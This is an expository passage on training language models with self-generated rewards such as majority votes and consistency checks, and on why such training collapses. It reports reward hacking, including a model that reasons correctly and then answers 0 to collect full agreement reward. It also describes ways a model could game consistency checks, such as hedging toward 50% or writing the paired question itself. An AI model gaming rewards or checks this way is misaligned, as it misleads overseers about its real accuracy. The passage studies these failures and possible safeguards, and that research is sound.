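A model that always gives the same answer earns the maximum reward, because it always agrees with itself. Researchers call this reward hacking, because the model raises its reward in a way its designers did not intend. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an example from a 3-billion-parameter model trained on science questions. One question asked how to prepare a sugar solution, and the model's reasoning reached the correct 68.4 grams. Another asked for the top speed of a wheel, and the reasoning reached the correct formula. In both cases the model then gave 0 as its final answer and received full reward.

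He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, explain why agreement grows. Let p be the probability that the model gives the majority answer, and let β be the strength of the penalty for moving away from the current model. The best response to the reward changes p to

p* = p e^(1/β) / (p e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

This multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β). If that factor is 3, an answer with a probability of 40% rises to 67% after one step, 86% after two and 95% after three. Real training moves only part of the way at each step. The calculation is the same whether the answer is right or wrong. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) had already argued that the probability of the model's most likely answer converges to 1, and that training therefore entrenches the answer if it is wrong.

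He and colleagues also trained a model on 25 problems one at a time, using a related reward for confidence. In 22 cases, training only strengthened the model's initial preference, right or wrong. When they trained on larger sets with five different rewards based on the model's own outputs, accuracy rose and then fell with nearly all the settings they tried. The most stable settings delayed the collapse until about 1,000 steps. *From the Inside Out* (2026) trained a model on problems from a 2024 mathematics competition. Agreement rose faster than it did when the model was trained with correct labels, but accuracy did not rise to match.

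### Why wrong labels can still help

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) explains how accuracy on other problems can rise even if training on a problem mostly strengthens the model's existing answer. Each training step combines the changes from a whole batch of problems. In the models measured, a problem's own label accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem, and the other problems accounted for the rest. A wrong label therefore has little effect unless many wrong labels push the model in the same direction.

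Random errors in rewards can cancel out. Suppose right answers get a reward of 1 and wrong ones get 0, but each reward is reversed at random with probability ε. Right answers then average 1 − ε and wrong ones average ε, so the gap between them shrinks from 1 to 1 − 2ε. With ε at 30%, the average update is 40% as large but points in the same direction. Wilson and colleagues confirmed that randomly reversing up to 30% of rewards did not change the direction. When they instead selected the same share by a rule, reversing rewards for the longest correct answers and the shortest incorrect ones, the update no longer pointed in the right direction.

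Majority-vote errors behaved like the random errors. In five models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, updates based on majority votes were about as similar to updates based on correct answers as two updates based on correct answers to different problems were to each other. In one batch, the majority answer was wrong on 76 problems, but the update still made a correct answer more likely on 82% of them. Training on correct answers still led to better final performance than training on majority votes.

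This helps to explain both the gains and the collapse. Scattered mistakes cancel out, but once a model starts answering 0 to everything, its wrong labels all push it towards 0. It also limits how much such training can help with the questions evaluators worry about most. Wilson and colleagues expect it to fail on widely held misconceptions, where the errors are shared. A human simulator's errors are also shared, because it goes wrong whenever people would be fooled, and averaging over more questions will not remove them.

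### Training on what actually happened

Forecasting questions offer an alternative, because many of them eventually get an answer. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) used news articles to write roughly 52,000 questions with known outcomes, such as who would become prime minister of Ukraine. They trained models to give an answer and the probability q that it was right. Part of the reward was a version of the Brier score, 1 − (1 − q)² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one.

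If an answer has a chance c of being right, the average score is

2cq − q²

which is highest when q = c. A model that always states 50% scores (c − 0.5)² less than this on average. Moving every probability to 50% is therefore a losing strategy here, whereas the negation and paraphrase rules reward it.

The trained 8-billion-parameter model became more accurate and better calibrated on events after its training period. It also became much more consistent on the long-term questions from Paleka and colleagues, which nobody can score yet. Andrews points out that the training did not target consistency. The improvement is therefore better evidence than if the training had rewarded consistency, which could have taught the model tricks for passing those particular checks. The improvement still does not show that the long-term forecasts are accurate.

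A model trained on questions with known outcomes can still learn shortcuts. When Chandak and colleagues left in hints that gave away the answers to training questions, the model became worse at forecasting, possibly because it had learned to look for hints.

### What might keep a check useful

Developers can leave some rules out of training and use them only for testing. Tests of this kind showed that the gains from both prompting and ArbitrageForecaster were narrow. But a developer who tries many versions of a model and keeps whichever does best on the reserved rules is optimising for those rules as well. Testing the old rules on new questions is weaker still, because moving answers towards 50% helps a model pass on any question.

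Paleka and colleagues suggest drawing rules at random for each training question, or having a second model write checks that the first is likely to fail, but they have not tried either. Some majority-vote methods already use a wider range of questions. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, describes one that rewards agreement across related questions and takes labels from a slowly changing copy of the model. Another method intervenes when correct answers begin to disappear from the votes. According to the survey, the reward in such methods still depends on the model's own answers.

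Adversarial search has been good at finding faults, but only in models that were not trained on what it found. Fluri and colleagues did not train the chess engine on the inconsistent positions their search found. Such training would probably remove many inconsistencies, but not errors that are consistent with one another.

Asking related questions in separate sessions prevents a model from just making the numbers on a list add up. But a model can get around this by writing the related question itself. In the 2023 prompting experiment, GPT-4 received each question separately but wrote the opposite question itself, and a model could learn to do the same in training. Separate sessions should give more protection when the related question is hard to guess, as when an evaluator asks for the chance of A given some event B that the question about A did not mention.

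Anchors have the best record so far. Shafayat and colleagues set aside 1% of the DAPO problems, about 170, and used their correct answers to decide when to stop training. This preserved nearly all of the peak accuracy on other tests. Two remedies that needed no correct answers also helped:

- Taking the majority labels from the original model, and keeping them fixed, made training much more stable. A model can no longer raise its reward by changing the labels to suit its answers, but it still learns the original model's mistakes.
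- Training on only the easiest third of the problems delayed the collapse, even when the researchers judged ease by how strongly the model's answers agreed.

Training on very small sets of problems also avoided collapse, probably because the model soon agreed with itself on all of them and could gain nothing more. Developers cannot use any of these methods to check whether the model is right on questions unlike those with known answers. For instance, checking a model against 170 solved competition problems would not reveal that it had begun to tell people what they wanted to hear about politics.

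Rewarding a model for passing a check is much safer when the check can prove the answer correct. He and colleagues give the example of integration, where finding a formula is hard but testing it numerically at many points is easy. A wrong formula will almost always fail at some of the points, so agreeing with itself earns the model little reward. They report early evidence that rewards based on this gap between finding and checking keep improving a model without the usual collapse.
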